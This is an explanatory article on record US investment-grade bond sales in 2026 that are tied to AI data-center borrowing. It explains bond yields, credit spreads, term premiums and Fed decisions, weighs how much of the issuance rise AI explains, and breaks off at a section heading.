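# Record US investment-grade bond issuance in 2026: AI borrowing and its effect on interest rates

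## How bond sales, Treasury yields and the Fed's rate are linked

Investors, economists and central bankers disagree about whether record borrowing for artificial intelligence (AI) raised interest rates for other borrowers in the United States in 2026. American companies outside the financial sector sold $940 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first ten months of the year, a third more than a year earlier, largely because of AI. Over much the same period, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note, a government bond that lenders use as a reference for pricing mortgages and company loans, rose from about 4% to about 5%. Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, said in September that competition for capital from AI companies "partly explains the increase in yields", as Roytburg reported in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are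 up* (2026).

"Everyone else" here means borrowers with no part in the AI build-out, such as a family taking out a mortgage or the federal government. Meta's bond sales could change what these borrowers pay by affecting yields, so it helps to know what a yield is and what goes into it.

### Prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower promises to pay a fixed amount of interest each year (the coupon) and to repay the original sum (the face value) on a set date (the maturity). A bond counts as investment grade if rating agencies think the risk of default is low, which means a rating of BBB- or better at S&P and Fitch and Baa3 or better at Moody's. Many insurers and pension funds have rules that keep most of their money in investment-grade bonds, so companies that can issue them can borrow from a much larger pool of money.

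The payments on a bond never change, so when interest rates move, its price has to do the adjusting. Suppose the Treasury, the US finance ministry, sells a ten-year note with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of $40 a year. A buyer who pays $1,000 earns 4%, roughly the going rate in February 2026. Now suppose rates rise and new ten-year notes pay $50 a year, roughly the going rate in mid-September. Nobody will give $1,000 for $40 a year when the same money buys $50. The price of the older note drops until its buyer also earns 5%. With interest paid once a year, to keep the sum short, and nearly the full ten years still to run, that price is:

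$40 × 7.72 + $1,000 × 0.614 ≈ $923

At an interest rate of 5%, 7.72 is the value today of receiving $1 a year for ten years, and 0.614 is the value today of a single dollar received in ten years. Someone who pays $923 for the bond collects $40 a year and a $77 gain at the end, which together return 5% a year. That annual return, earned by buying at today's price and holding to maturity, is the bond's yield. "Yields rose" and "bond prices fell" therefore mean the same thing. Traders count changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. One basis point on $1 billion of debt is $100,000 a year in interest.

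The note in the example lost 7.7% of its value when its yield rose by one percentage point. A bond's duration is the approximate percentage fall in its price for a one-point rise in its yield. At the yields of late 2026, duration is around 8 for a new ten-year note and around 15 for a new thirty-year bond, so $1 billion of thirty-year bonds carries about as much interest-rate risk as $2 billion of ten-year notes. Analysts call that $2 billion the ten-year equivalent of the thirty-year bonds, and they use ten-year equivalents to add up the interest-rate risk of debts of different lengths.

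Gross issuance is the total value of the bonds that borrowers sell in a period, and net issuance is that total minus the bonds they repay. A company that sells $10 billion of bonds and uses $6 billion of the proceeds to repay old ones has raised only $4 billion of new money from investors. The $940 billion above is gross issuance, so it overstates how much extra money investors had to find.

### What a company pays on top of the Treasury

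Investors treat US Treasuries as free of default risk. A company has to offer more, and the difference between its yield and that of a Treasury with a similar maturity is the credit spread:

corporate yield = Treasury yield + credit spread

Figures from the first week of October show the proportions. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, put the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.3% and added that even Meta had to offer lenders more than 7%. In round numbers:

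7.0% = 5.3% + 1.7 percentage points

This estimate is rough because AFP gives no maturity for Meta's bonds. If they run for thirty years, they should be compared with the thirty-year Treasury, which normally yields more than the ten-year, so the spread would be smaller. Riskier companies that specialize in cloud data centers were paying above 9%, according to the same report. Their spread over the same 5.3% Treasury yield was about 3.7 points.

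When investors grow wary of lending to Meta, or already own enough Meta bonds, Meta's spread widens and its own borrowing costs rise. When the Treasury yield rises, nearly every borrower pays more, because lenders add their margin to it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026) describes the usual example, home loans, whose rates lenders set as a spread over the ten-year Treasury yield. Much of the disagreement about 2026 is about this difference. The hyperscalers (the companies that run very large cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) may well have raised their own borrowing costs without raising mortgage rates, so proof that Meta pays more than it used to does not show whether home buyers do too.

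### What goes into a Treasury yield

The Fed steers a single very short-term rate, the federal funds rate. *Fed raises rates to 3.75% to 4.00% as inflation remains elevated* (Nordqvist, 2026) defines it as the rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. The Federal Open Market Committee, which has twelve votes, picks a target range for it at regular meetings. The Fed does not set the ten-year Treasury yield, and its decisions affect other borrowing costs less directly.

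Expectations about short-term rates link the ten-year Treasury yield to the Fed's rate. An investor with money to put away for ten years can buy the ten-year note, or can lend for a few months at a time and keep renewing at whatever short-term rates turn out to be. The note therefore has to yield about the average short-term rate that investors expect over the decade, usually plus an extra amount called the term premium. This premium compensates the note's owner for a risk that short-term lenders mostly avoid, which is that inflation or interest rates may turn out higher than expected and reduce the note's value.

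Treasury yield = expected average short-term rate + term premium

September 16, the day of the Fed's only rate change of the year so far, offers numbers for this sum too. The ten-year yield had just reached 5%. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh gave the median official's view of the appropriate federal funds rate as 4.1% at the end of 2026 and again at the end of 2027. (The new target range was 3.75% to 4%. One more quarter-point rise would put its midpoint at 4.125%, and 12 of 18 officials expected exactly one more that year, as Irwin reported in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (2026).) If investors had expected short-term rates to stay at that level for the whole decade, then:

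5.0% = 4.1% + 0.9 percentage points

The 0.9-point estimate of the term premium is unreliable because it uses the 4.1% rate that officials thought appropriate through the end of 2027, not the average rate investors expected over ten years. If investors expected the Fed to keep its rate at 4.1% for two years and then at 3.5% for eight, the average would be about 3.6% and the term premium would be 1.4 points.

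Market prices can also suggest a smaller term premium. On November 19 two-year Treasuries yielded 4.76% and ten-year Treasuries 5.04%, according to EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.06 point over week* (2026). A two-year yield so far above 4.1% suggests that investors expected the Fed to set a higher rate than its officials had projected in September. If investors expected the Fed's rate to average 4.76% over the decade, the term premium was under 0.3 percentage points. Economists can't observe the premium directly, so they estimate it with statistical models, and the results depend on assumptions like this one. The gap between 0.3 and 1.4 is about as large as the rise in the ten-year yield since February, which helps explain why informed people disagree about what moved the yield.

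Bond sales can raise long-term yields through either the term premium or expected short-term rates. Someone has to hold each new long-term bond, whether the Treasury or Meta sold it. If investors already own as much long-term debt as they want, they will buy more only at a lower price, which raises the term premium and therefore yields. Economists call it crowding out when one borrower's demand for funds raises the cost of borrowing for others in this way. A borrowing boom could also speed up the economy enough to make investors expect the Fed to keep short-term rates higher.

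Long-term yields often move well before the Fed does because they reflect investors' expectations of its future rate. According to the minutes of the Fed's July meeting, market prices already fully reflected a quarter-point rise by September, although the committee had not changed its rate all year. A widely expected announcement may therefore hardly move the ten-year yield on the day.

### Treasury yields from January to early December

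The daily "ten-year yield" that most publications quote comes from the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026). The Treasury fits a curve through market prices and reads off the yield at each standard maturity, and the Fed republishes the result. A news agency may instead quote a trade made during the day, so small differences between reports are normal.

The ten-year Treasury yield was a little above 4% in the first months of 2026. YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026) lists it at 4.08% on February 20 and 4.03% on February 23, down from 4.42% a year earlier.

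In May investors sold long-term Treasuries heavily, and the thirty-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. By June 3, Treasury yields had fallen from their May highs but were still above their level at the start of the year, Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*.

Yields climbed for longer over the summer. They rose by 25 to 30 basis points between the Fed's June and July meetings, according to the July minutes. Yields on Treasuries of two to ten years then rose by around another 35 basis points between the July and September meetings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September. The thirty-year yield was already between 5.19% and 5.31% in the week of August 17, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) from FRED,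 the St. Louis Fed's database. The ten-year yield reached 5% in mid-September and ended the month at 5.29%. AFP put it at more than 5.3% in early October, the highest since 2002.

Yields then fell part of the way back in October. The ten-year yield eased to 5.22% on October 8, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026) described as the first real pause since the yield had passed 5%. By October 30 it was 4.94%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell 35 basis points over the month and the thirty-year yield fell 33. The ten-year's decline reversed a little over a quarter of its climb since late February.

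In early November the ten-year Treasury yield fell further, to 4.90%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.90%, Erasing the Autumn Spike* (2026) described the autumn rise as fully reversed. That is fair when measuring from September, but the yield was still almost nine-tenths of a percentage point above its February level. It was back at 5.10% on November 12 and stood at 5.04% a week later. Near the end of the month it was down to 4.85%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026), and then, around the turn of the month, it jumped 13 basis points in a day to 5.06%. That reading, the latest as of December 3, is about one percentage point above the late-February level and about a quarter of a point below the peak.

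### The Fed's decisions in 2026

The Fed changed its rate once in the same period. The statement it issues after each meeting gives the target range, the vote and the dissenters' reasons (Federal Reserve, 2026). *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) also gives these details for October.

| Decision | Target range | Vote | Votes against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
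| January 28 | 3.5–3.75%, no change | 10–2 | Two wanted a cut | Federal Reserve |
| March 18 | 3.5–3.75%, no change | 11–1 | One wanted a cut | Federal Reserve |
| April 29 | 3.5–3.75%, no change | 8–4 | One wanted a cut; three objected to wording that leaned toward cuts | Federal Reserve |
| June 17 | 3.5–3.75%, no change | 12–0 | None | Federal Reserve |
| July 29 | 3.5–3.75%, no change | 9–3 | Three wanted a rise | Federal Reserve |
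| September 16 | 3.75–4%, up a quarter point | 12–0 | None | Federal Reserve |
| October 28 | 3.75–4%, no change | 10–2 | Two wanted a rise | Gioino |

In January, the dissenters thought the Fed's rate was too high, but by July the dissenters thought it was too low. Between those meetings, Warsh succeeded Jerome Powell as chair, and he led his first meeting in June. The September increase was the Fed's first since 2023 and reversed a cut from December 2025. Irwin describes it as a response to inflation that had stayed above the Fed's 2% target for nearly six years and had picked up again after the Iran war drove up energy prices.

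From February to early December, the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, while the ten-year yield rose by about a full point. Investors may have come to expect several more increases, or may have begun to demand a larger term premium. Either change would have raised the ten-year yield without any change in the federal funds rate, so the gap alone does not show why the yield rose more.

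Just before the Fed's October meeting, traders put the chance of another rate increase in December at 78%, according to figures from the exchange operator CME Group that Gioino cites. The Fed's next decision is due on December 9 (Once, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, 2026).

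## What companies borrowed in 2026 and how much was for AI

The $940 billion total for the first ten months of 2026 excludes bank loans, bonds rated below investment grade, and all debt sold by banks and insurers. It isn't clear who compiled the figure, so we can't tell whether it includes a few borderline cases, such as bonds that an American company sells in euros.

A rise of a third puts the first ten months of 2025 at about $705 billion:

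$940 billion ÷ 1.333 ≈ $705 billion

Companies therefore sold about $235 billion more in bonds than in the same months of 2025. If the increase was "largely because of AI", AI borrowers should account for most of it.

Barclays analysts expected US companies to sell $2.46 trillion of bonds in 2026, according to *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion* (2026). They forecast that net issuance, which subtracts repayments, would reach $945 billion for the full year, up 30% from $726 billion in 2025. The net figure includes bonds sold by banks.

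### The record total

Sales of US investment-grade bonds by all kinds of issuer so far in 2026 reached a record $1.76 trillion on Monday, October 26, by Bloomberg's count (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*). The old record was about $1.75 trillion for all of 2020, when companies borrowed heavily to get through the pandemic. The total for 2025 was $1.59 trillion, according to *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24.

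These totals are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2020, so bond sales that year would be worth about $2.2 trillion in today's money. To match that, companies would have had to sell more than $400 billion of bonds in the last nine weeks of 2026.

Companies sold $115 billion of investment-grade bonds in one week of March 2026, just short of the weekly record from 2020, according to Bloomberg's *From Amazon to Airbnb, US Blue-Chip Bond Sales Flirt With Record* (2026). Farran's *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (2026) reported that they had sold $175 billion in June by the 26th, 60% more than at the same time a year earlier. August is usually quiet, with average sales of about $95 billion since 2019, but a single week early in August 2026 brought about $80 billion, according to 金融界's *美国投资级债券发行潮持续升温* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial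 news site. The same report put the year's total at $1.4 trillion by August 10, about 9% ahead of the pace of 2020.

Nineteen issuers sold bonds on August 10, the most in one day since early January. A weak jobs report the Friday before had pushed Treasury yields down, and companies hurried to borrow before new inflation figures could push yields back up. Bond sales and yields affect each other, which makes it harder to infer cause and effect from their timing.

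American non-financial companies sold $940 billion of the $1.76 trillion in bonds. The other $820 billion includes borrowing by banks and by foreign issuers, which also sell bonds in the US market. 金融界 mentions overseas banks among the sellers on August 10. The growth figures don't fit together exactly. Ehsan reports that sales a week before the record, at about $1.7 trillion, were about 29% ahead of the same point in 2025, which implies about $1.32 trillion a year earlier and a rise of about $380 billion. If American non-financial companies supplied $235 billion of that rise, other issuers supplied about $145 billion and kept roughly 47% of the market.

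However, financial firms' share of US corporate issuance fell to its lowest in at least a decade, according to 董 (2026), *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, an account of Bloomberg's reporting published on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Foreign non-financial companies may have made up the difference, or the $940 billion and the $1.76 trillion may follow different counting rules. The split of $235 billion and $145 billion is therefore only rough.

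SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, publishes a count that also includes bonds below investment grade. *Surging issuance reflects confidence overcoming uncertainty* (Barnes, 2026) reports that this count reached $1.01 trillion through April, up 28.2% from a year earlier. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) puts it at $1.9 trillion through August, up 29.8%. The compilers differ by hundreds of billions of dollars on how much companies borrowed, but their growth rates are fairly close, at 28% to 30% for the whole market and about 33% for non-financial companies.

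| Total | Period in 2026 | Compiler | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $940 billion | January to October | Unclear | Investment-grade bonds of American non-financial companies |
| $1.76 trillion | To October 26 | Bloomberg | US investment-grade bonds, including those of banks and foreign issuers |
| $1.9 trillion | January to August | SIFMA | US corporate bonds, including those below investment grade |
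| $6.61 trillion | To October 29 | Bloomberg | Bonds of companies, financial firms and governments worldwide, all ratings |

### Competing totals for AI

A bond rarely pays for one identifiable thing. Amazon can spend the proceeds on data centers and its sales revenue on warehouses, or the reverse, and its accounts will look much the same. Anyone adding up AI-related debt therefore has to choose what to count, such as everything certain companies borrow or only the deals that seem to be for AI. They also have to decide whether to include debt in foreign currencies, low-rated bonds, loans and private deals.

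Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, takes the first approach and gives figures by company. Amazon had sold $63 billion of bonds in dollars in 2026 and about $36 billion in other currencies. Alphabet had sold $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies. Meta and Oracle had each sold $25 billion in dollars, and Microsoft had sold none. The four companies that sold bonds raised $158 billion in dollars and about $229 billion in all.

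The other totals range from $130 billion to $599 billion. The smallest is from the fund manager Vanguard. Bloomberg counted more than $300 billion, according to *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026) gives the largest total but does not name who compiled it.

| Compiler | AI-related total for 2026 | Period | Currencies | Debts and borrowers |
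|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | About $130 billion | Part of the year | US market | Investment-grade bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Invesco | $229 billion | To late November | Dollars ($158 billion) and others | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle |
| Bloomberg | Over $300 billion | To October 26 | Worldwide | AI-related investment-grade debt |
| Bloomberg | Nearly $368 billion | To October 29 | Worldwide | Bonds of all ratings from cloud companies and data-center developers |
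| Goldman Sachs | $489 billion | To August | Unclear | AI-related debt |
| Morgan Stanley | Nearly $570 billion (forecast) | Full year | Worldwide | AI-related borrowing |
| Not named | $599 billion | To November 29 | Worldwide | Investment-grade and lower-rated bonds, leveraged loans and private debt |

Vanguard's and Invesco's figures probably differ mostly because they cover different dates and currencies. Vanguard puts its $130 billion at about 11% of US investment-grade supply, which implies total supply of about $1.2 trillion. Supply for the year reached that level around early July, so Vanguard's figure probably covers only half the year. It also leaves out Amazon's and Alphabet's non-dollar bonds, which total $71 billion in Brill's figures.

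Bloomberg's two totals are only three days apart, but the larger one includes borrowers without an investment-grade rating, such as CoreWeave, which rents computing power to Meta and other technology companies. The totals may also cover different industries, since a chipmaker like Nvidia sells AI-related bonds but is neither a cloud company nor a data-center developer.

Loans and private debt explain much of the step up to $599 billion. About $80 billion of that came in November, which leaves about $519 billion for the first ten months, or $150 billion more than Bloomberg's figure for cloud and data-center bonds. Much AI borrowing goes through companies set up for a single deal. The rocket company SpaceX has committed to one such financing of roughly $40 billion, as Ehsan describes. An entity under the investment firm Apollo is to sell bonds privately to buy Nvidia chips, then lease the chips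 to SpaceX for about five years. The bonds would be the entity's debt, not SpaceX's. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone have lined up $63 billion for a similar entity, which would buy equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease it to the AI company Anthropic from 2027. A count of bonds by company name would miss both deals, while a count of all AI-related debt would probably include them once they close.

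Goldman Sachs' figure is the hardest to compare with the others. If Goldman used the same rules as the unnamed compiler, AI companies would have borrowed $489 billion by August and only about $30 billion more by the end of October, which seems too little for two months that included several very large deals. Goldman probably defines AI borrowing more broadly. The bank also compiles a narrower series that covers only AI-related bonds in dollars, and MacroBusiness' *AI debt binge puts upward pressure on interest rates* (2026) is based on a chart of that series.

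Some widely repeated figures measure something other than a year's bond sales. Debt tied to AI had reached $1.2 trillion by October 2025, or 14% of the investment-grade market, according to figures from the fund manager M&G in Quartz (2026). That is the stock of bonds outstanding, including many that companies sold years earlier, so it can't be compared with annual sales. JPMorgan put AI companies' debt at 68% of new long-term Treasury borrowing, the figure in the headline of Tiarsmith (2026). That ratio depends as much on how the government borrows as on how much AI companies borrow.

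Bloomberg's $368 billion is more than six times the figure for the same part of 2025, so cloud and data-center companies had sold less than $61 billion of bonds by late October of that year. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds at the end of that month, and a comparison that stops on October 29 may well miss the deal. Including it would lower the multiple to about four. Bloomberg's $300 billion is "nearly three times" the total for all of 2025, and the $599 billion is a little over two and a half times the 2025 total of $226 billion. Borrowing grew very fast by any of these measures, but much of the difference between "six times" and "double" comes from which 2025 figure is used as the base.

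### The largest deals

Companies had completed nine US bond sales of at least $25 billion in 2026 by late October, 第一财经 reports. Technology companies made eight of them, and the ninth paid for an acquisition by the media company Skydance. The table lists some of the biggest, along with the technology deals of late 2025 that started this run of large sales.

| Date | Borrower | Size | Reported by |
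|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | $18 billion | Quartz |
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | Quartz |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | $17.5 billion | Quartz |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $15 billion | Quartz |
| March 2026 | Amazon | About $54 billion | Quartz |
| June 2026 | Nvidia | $25 billion | Farran |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $25 billion | Farran |
| By late October 2026 | Skydance (acquisition) | At least $25 billion | 第一财经 |

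Meta's $30 billion bond sale was at the time the largest investment-grade sale on record by a company that wasn't acquiring another company. Amazon's sale in March was almost twice as large. After Amazon's sale, Bank of America raised its forecast for the hyperscalers' 2026 bond sales from $140 billion to $175 billion. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for AI-related debt also rose during the year, from $400 billion in Barnes's article to nearly $570 billion in Farran's, though the two forecasts may not cover the same kinds of debt.

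With these sales Amazon became the fourth-largest bond issuer in the world in 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and the United Kingdom, according to 董. The ranking probably covers only syndicated bonds, which a group of banks places with investors. It must leave out most of the debt governments sell at auction, since the US Treasury would otherwise be first. Five of the ten largest corporate issuers in the United States were technology companies, in a market where banks had long held the top places.

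### Refinancing and acquisitions

Companies also sell bonds to repay old ones and to buy other companies. Barnes names both as causes of the boom, alongside AI. Barnes also cites bank estimates that companies had more than $1 trillion of debt to refinance in 2026, much of it borrowed in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were very low.

Refinancing on that scale accounts for more than half of the $1.76 trillion, but it does little to explain why sales rose. At the end of 2025, JPMorgan expected investment-grade redemptions (bonds that reach maturity or that companies repay early) to be just above $1 trillion in 2026, almost the same as in 2025, according to Oninvest's *AI boom will lead to record bond offering in 2026* (2025). If companies repay the same amount in both years, any increase in sales is new borrowing. JPMorgan's forecast shows how strong this effect is. A 17% rise in gross issuance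 would have lifted net issuance by 54%, to $802 billion:

2025: about $1.54 trillion sold − $1.02 trillion repaid = $0.52 trillion

2026: about $1.81 trillion sold − $1.01 trillion repaid = $0.80 trillion

Sales had grown 29% by mid-October, well above that forecast. If JPMorgan was right about redemptions, net issuance will have grown by well over 50%, and investors had to supply much more new money than in 2025.

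The hyperscalers had little old debt to replace. Brill estimates that their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024. The five companies sold $350 billion of bonds in 2025 and 2026, based on Bank of America's count of $121 billion for 2025 and Brill's figures of $229 billion for 2026. The two totals don't cover quite the same debts, but they are close enough to suggest that almost all the money raised was new borrowing rather than refinancing.

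Borrowing for acquisitions is harder to measure. Brill says heavy bond issuance by technology companies and to fund acquisitions together ended a shortage of long-term bonds early in the year. Only one of the nine largest bond sales was for an acquisition, so acquisitions probably added less to borrowing than AI did, but many smaller sales could add up to a substantial sum.

### How much of the increase AI explains

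The hyperscalers' dollar bonds offer one way to test "largely because of AI" against the $235 billion. Bank of America's $121 billion for 2025 includes the $32.5 billion that Alphabet and Amazon sold in November, so the five companies sold at most about $89 billion in the first ten months. In 2026 they sold $158 billion, and Nvidia and SpaceX sold another $50 billion in June. If neither of those two had sold bonds in the same months of 2025, the increase is:

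$158 billion + $50 billion − $89 billion ≈ $119 billion

That is half of the $235 billion. The estimate could be too high, because Brill's article appeared on November 30 and some of the $158 billion may date from November, after the period in question. But the eight large technology deals were all complete by late October and together were worth at least $200 billion, so November's sales can't have changed the result much. On the other hand, the sum leaves out every smaller AI borrower, including data-center developers with investment-grade ratings, which makes it too low.

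Bloomberg's count gives a higher estimate because it includes those borrowers. Of its $300 billion of investment-grade AI debt, roughly $230 billion should be in dollars, after subtracting the $71 billion that Amazon and Alphabet raised in other currencies. Bloomberg's total for all of 2025 was a little over $100 billion, or about $70 billion without the two November deals. That makes the increase about $160 billion, or two-thirds of the $235 billion. Bloomberg's 2025 total is smaller than Bank of America's for the five hyperscalers alone, so Bloomberg must leave out some of their bonds as unrelated to AI. If it was stricter about this in 2025 than in 2026, the two-thirds estimate is too high.

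The rating agency Standard and Poor's estimated that worldwide bond issuance by non-financial companies would grow by about 14% with high technology included and about 7% without it. If technology companies made up a tenth of issuance the year before, 7% growth among the other companies would add 6.3 percentage points to the total, and technology would add the remaining 7.7 points, a little over half of the growth. That share is close to the lower of the two American estimates, although "high technology" includes companies that have little to do with AI.

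AI therefore explains between half and two-thirds of the rise in American non-financial bond sales. Bond sales unrelated to AI also rose, by roughly $75 billion to $115 billion from 2025. AI borrowers sold a little under a quarter of the $940 billion total.

AI's share of the increase is smaller in wider markets. AI accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the rise of about $380 billion in all US investment-grade bond issuance. Worldwide, including governments, banks and low-rated companies, cloud and data-center companies supplied about a third of the increase in bond sales, according to Bloomberg figures in 董's article. That was twice what governments added, but the comparison probably leaves out government bonds sold at auction, which would make AI's share look larger than it is.

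### Why companies with so much cash borrowed

Until recently the hyperscalers hardly needed the bond market. According to Bank of America figures in *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion*, the five companies sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and more than four times that in 2025. The Straits Times attributes the increase to the cost of competing in AI, which now exceeds even their cash reserves.

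The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, cites projections that nine hyperscalers will spend $4.1 trillion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets (capital spending) between 2026 and 2030, or about $820 billion a year. For comparison, capital spending by all non-financial companies in the United States was just above $3 trillion in 2025. Bloomberg's analysts estimate nearly $4.5 trillion over three years for a group that also includes neoclouds, the newer companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power.

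Brill finds the hyperscalers' new debt manageable relative to their earnings. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) has risen by $323 billion. The added debt equals a little over one year of the added earnings, a ratio few borrowers of this size can match.

But EBITDA doesn't subtract capital spending, so it can rise quickly while a company runs short of cash. For example, a company with EBITDA of $200 billion that pays $30 billion in taxes and interest and spends $220 billion on data centers would be $50 billion short for the year. Analysts call the amount left after these payments free cash flow. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, sell shares or borrow.

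When a company borrows instead of selling shares, its existing shareholders keep all the profit left after interest, and in the United States it can usually deduct that interest from its taxable income. Long-term bonds also suit buildings and power equipment that will be used for decades, though they suit AI chips less well because chips lose much of their value within several years. Meta still plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock, Ehsan reports, which suggests that even a company with access to the investment-grade market doesn't want to rely on bonds alone.

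Invesco expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. On that forecast, they would need roughly as much outside money in 2027 as the $229 billion that four of them raised from bonds in 2026, and their borrowing needs could start to decline in 2028. Brill also cites a projection that their EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling. If AI services bring in too little to meet that projection, the companies will have to cut their building plans or borrow for longer. Brill writes that Invesco is holding money back because so much still needs financing that it expects bonds to get cheaper. He therefore isn't simply promoting the companies' bonds, although a note to his article discloses that Invesco may hold some.

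## The argument that AI bonds push up Treasury yields

Amazon and the US Treasury both sell thirty-year bonds in dollars, and many of the same investors buy them. The simplest argument that AI borrowing raised everyone's interest rates starts from this overlap. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. AI companies are selling large amounts of bonds that are both long-dated and highly rated.
2. Insurers, pension funds and bond funds have limited room for long-term debt.
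3. Some of them buy AI companies' bonds in place of Treasuries, or sell Treasuries to offset the risk of the bonds they buy.
4. Neither the Treasury nor the AI companies cut back much when yields rise, so Treasury yields have to rise until investors are willing to hold all the debt.

### Long bonds from highly rated companies

The hyperscalers borrow for unusually long periods. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026), 41% of the bonds they sold in 2025 and 2026 mature in more than 15 years, compared with 16% of a broad index of US corporate bonds. The index includes old bonds with only a few years left to run, so the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Amazon has sold dollar bonds that mature as late as 2076. Chris Della Fave of the fund-raising adviser Post Oak Group told AFP (in The Straits Times) that AI accounts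 for 25% of all corporate bond issuance, up from 4% two years ago. AI accounts for nearly 40% of the supply of longer investment-grade bonds, according to Slok's *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG* (2026).

Ratings matter because investors who want the safety of Treasuries won't accept just any company's bonds instead. Microsoft has a higher credit rating than the US government, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*, but it is the only hyperscaler that sold no bonds in 2026. Oracle's bonds look much less like Treasuries. Reuters reported that by June the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen to 1.5% of the amount insured, from about 0.3% a year earlier.

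This first step assumes that AI companies add to the total interest-rate risk that investors have to hold. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas describe three ways this can happen. The most direct is selling bonds. They estimate that AI bond sales could add about an eighth as much interest-rate risk in 2026 as the Treasury's sales.

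Private loans can have the same effect. Private lenders usually want a floating interest rate, while data center owners want a fixed one. An owner can take a floating-rate loan and add an interest-rate swap, a contract to pay a bank a fixed rate for many years and receive a floating rate in return. The floating payments cancel out, so the owner owes a fixed rate, and someone else in the market takes on the interest-rate risk that a long-term lender would normally bear.

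The third way involves banks, which tend to swap their own bonds in the opposite direction, from fixed to floating. A bank that does this takes back the interest-rate risk it sold to investors. If Amazon's bonds crowd out a bank's, investors bear more interest-rate risk even though the total value of bonds is the same. Financial firms' share of US corporate bond sales fell to at least a ten-year low in 2026, but banks may not have sold fewer bonds, because the overall market was growing by more than a quarter.

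### Why investors have limited room

When interest rates fall, a life insurer that has promised to pay pensions in thirty years needs more money today to be sure of meeting the promise. It protects itself by owning long bonds, which gain value when rates fall. Once its bonds match its promises, buying more long bonds adds risk. Bond funds have a similar limit because their clients compare them with an index, and holding much longer bonds than the index is a large bet on interest rates. Insurers and funds can exceed these limits, but they want a higher yield for doing so.

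Roytburg puts the idea more simply, saying that there is a limited amount of money to lend at any given time. The pseudonymous blogger ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), in *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, objects that no such fixed pool exists, since banks create new deposits whenever they lend. The blogger argues that investors' willingness to take on interest-rate risk may be scarce instead. The argument based on risk is better because it works even if money is plentiful, though the blogger thinks the effect on Treasury yields is small.

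The effect on Treasury yields also depends on which limit investors reach first. Ramaswamy told Reuters that many institutions cap both their duration and their holdings of any one company's debt. A fund that has reached its cap on Amazon has to stop buying Amazon's bonds, but it can still buy Treasuries. That raises Amazon's credit spread but doesn't affect the Treasury yield. Only a fund close to its duration limit has to choose between Amazon's bonds and Treasuries.

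Some of the evidence that investors are running out of room concerns the cap on single companies. Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI businesses could support more than $2 trillion of further investment-grade debt, but that public markets may absorb less than $1 trillion of it by 2030. He attributes this limit to concentration and ratings, not duration. (Apollo arranges private loans, so it would benefit if he is right.) In Apollo's *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026), he reported that investors' orders fell from nearly $5 for each dollar of hyperscaler bonds in February to below $2 in July. One deal may explain much of that drop. The custody bank BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) reports that Amazon surprised investors with a large sale early that summer, and that demand for the other companies' bonds held up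 well.

### Who buys the extra bonds

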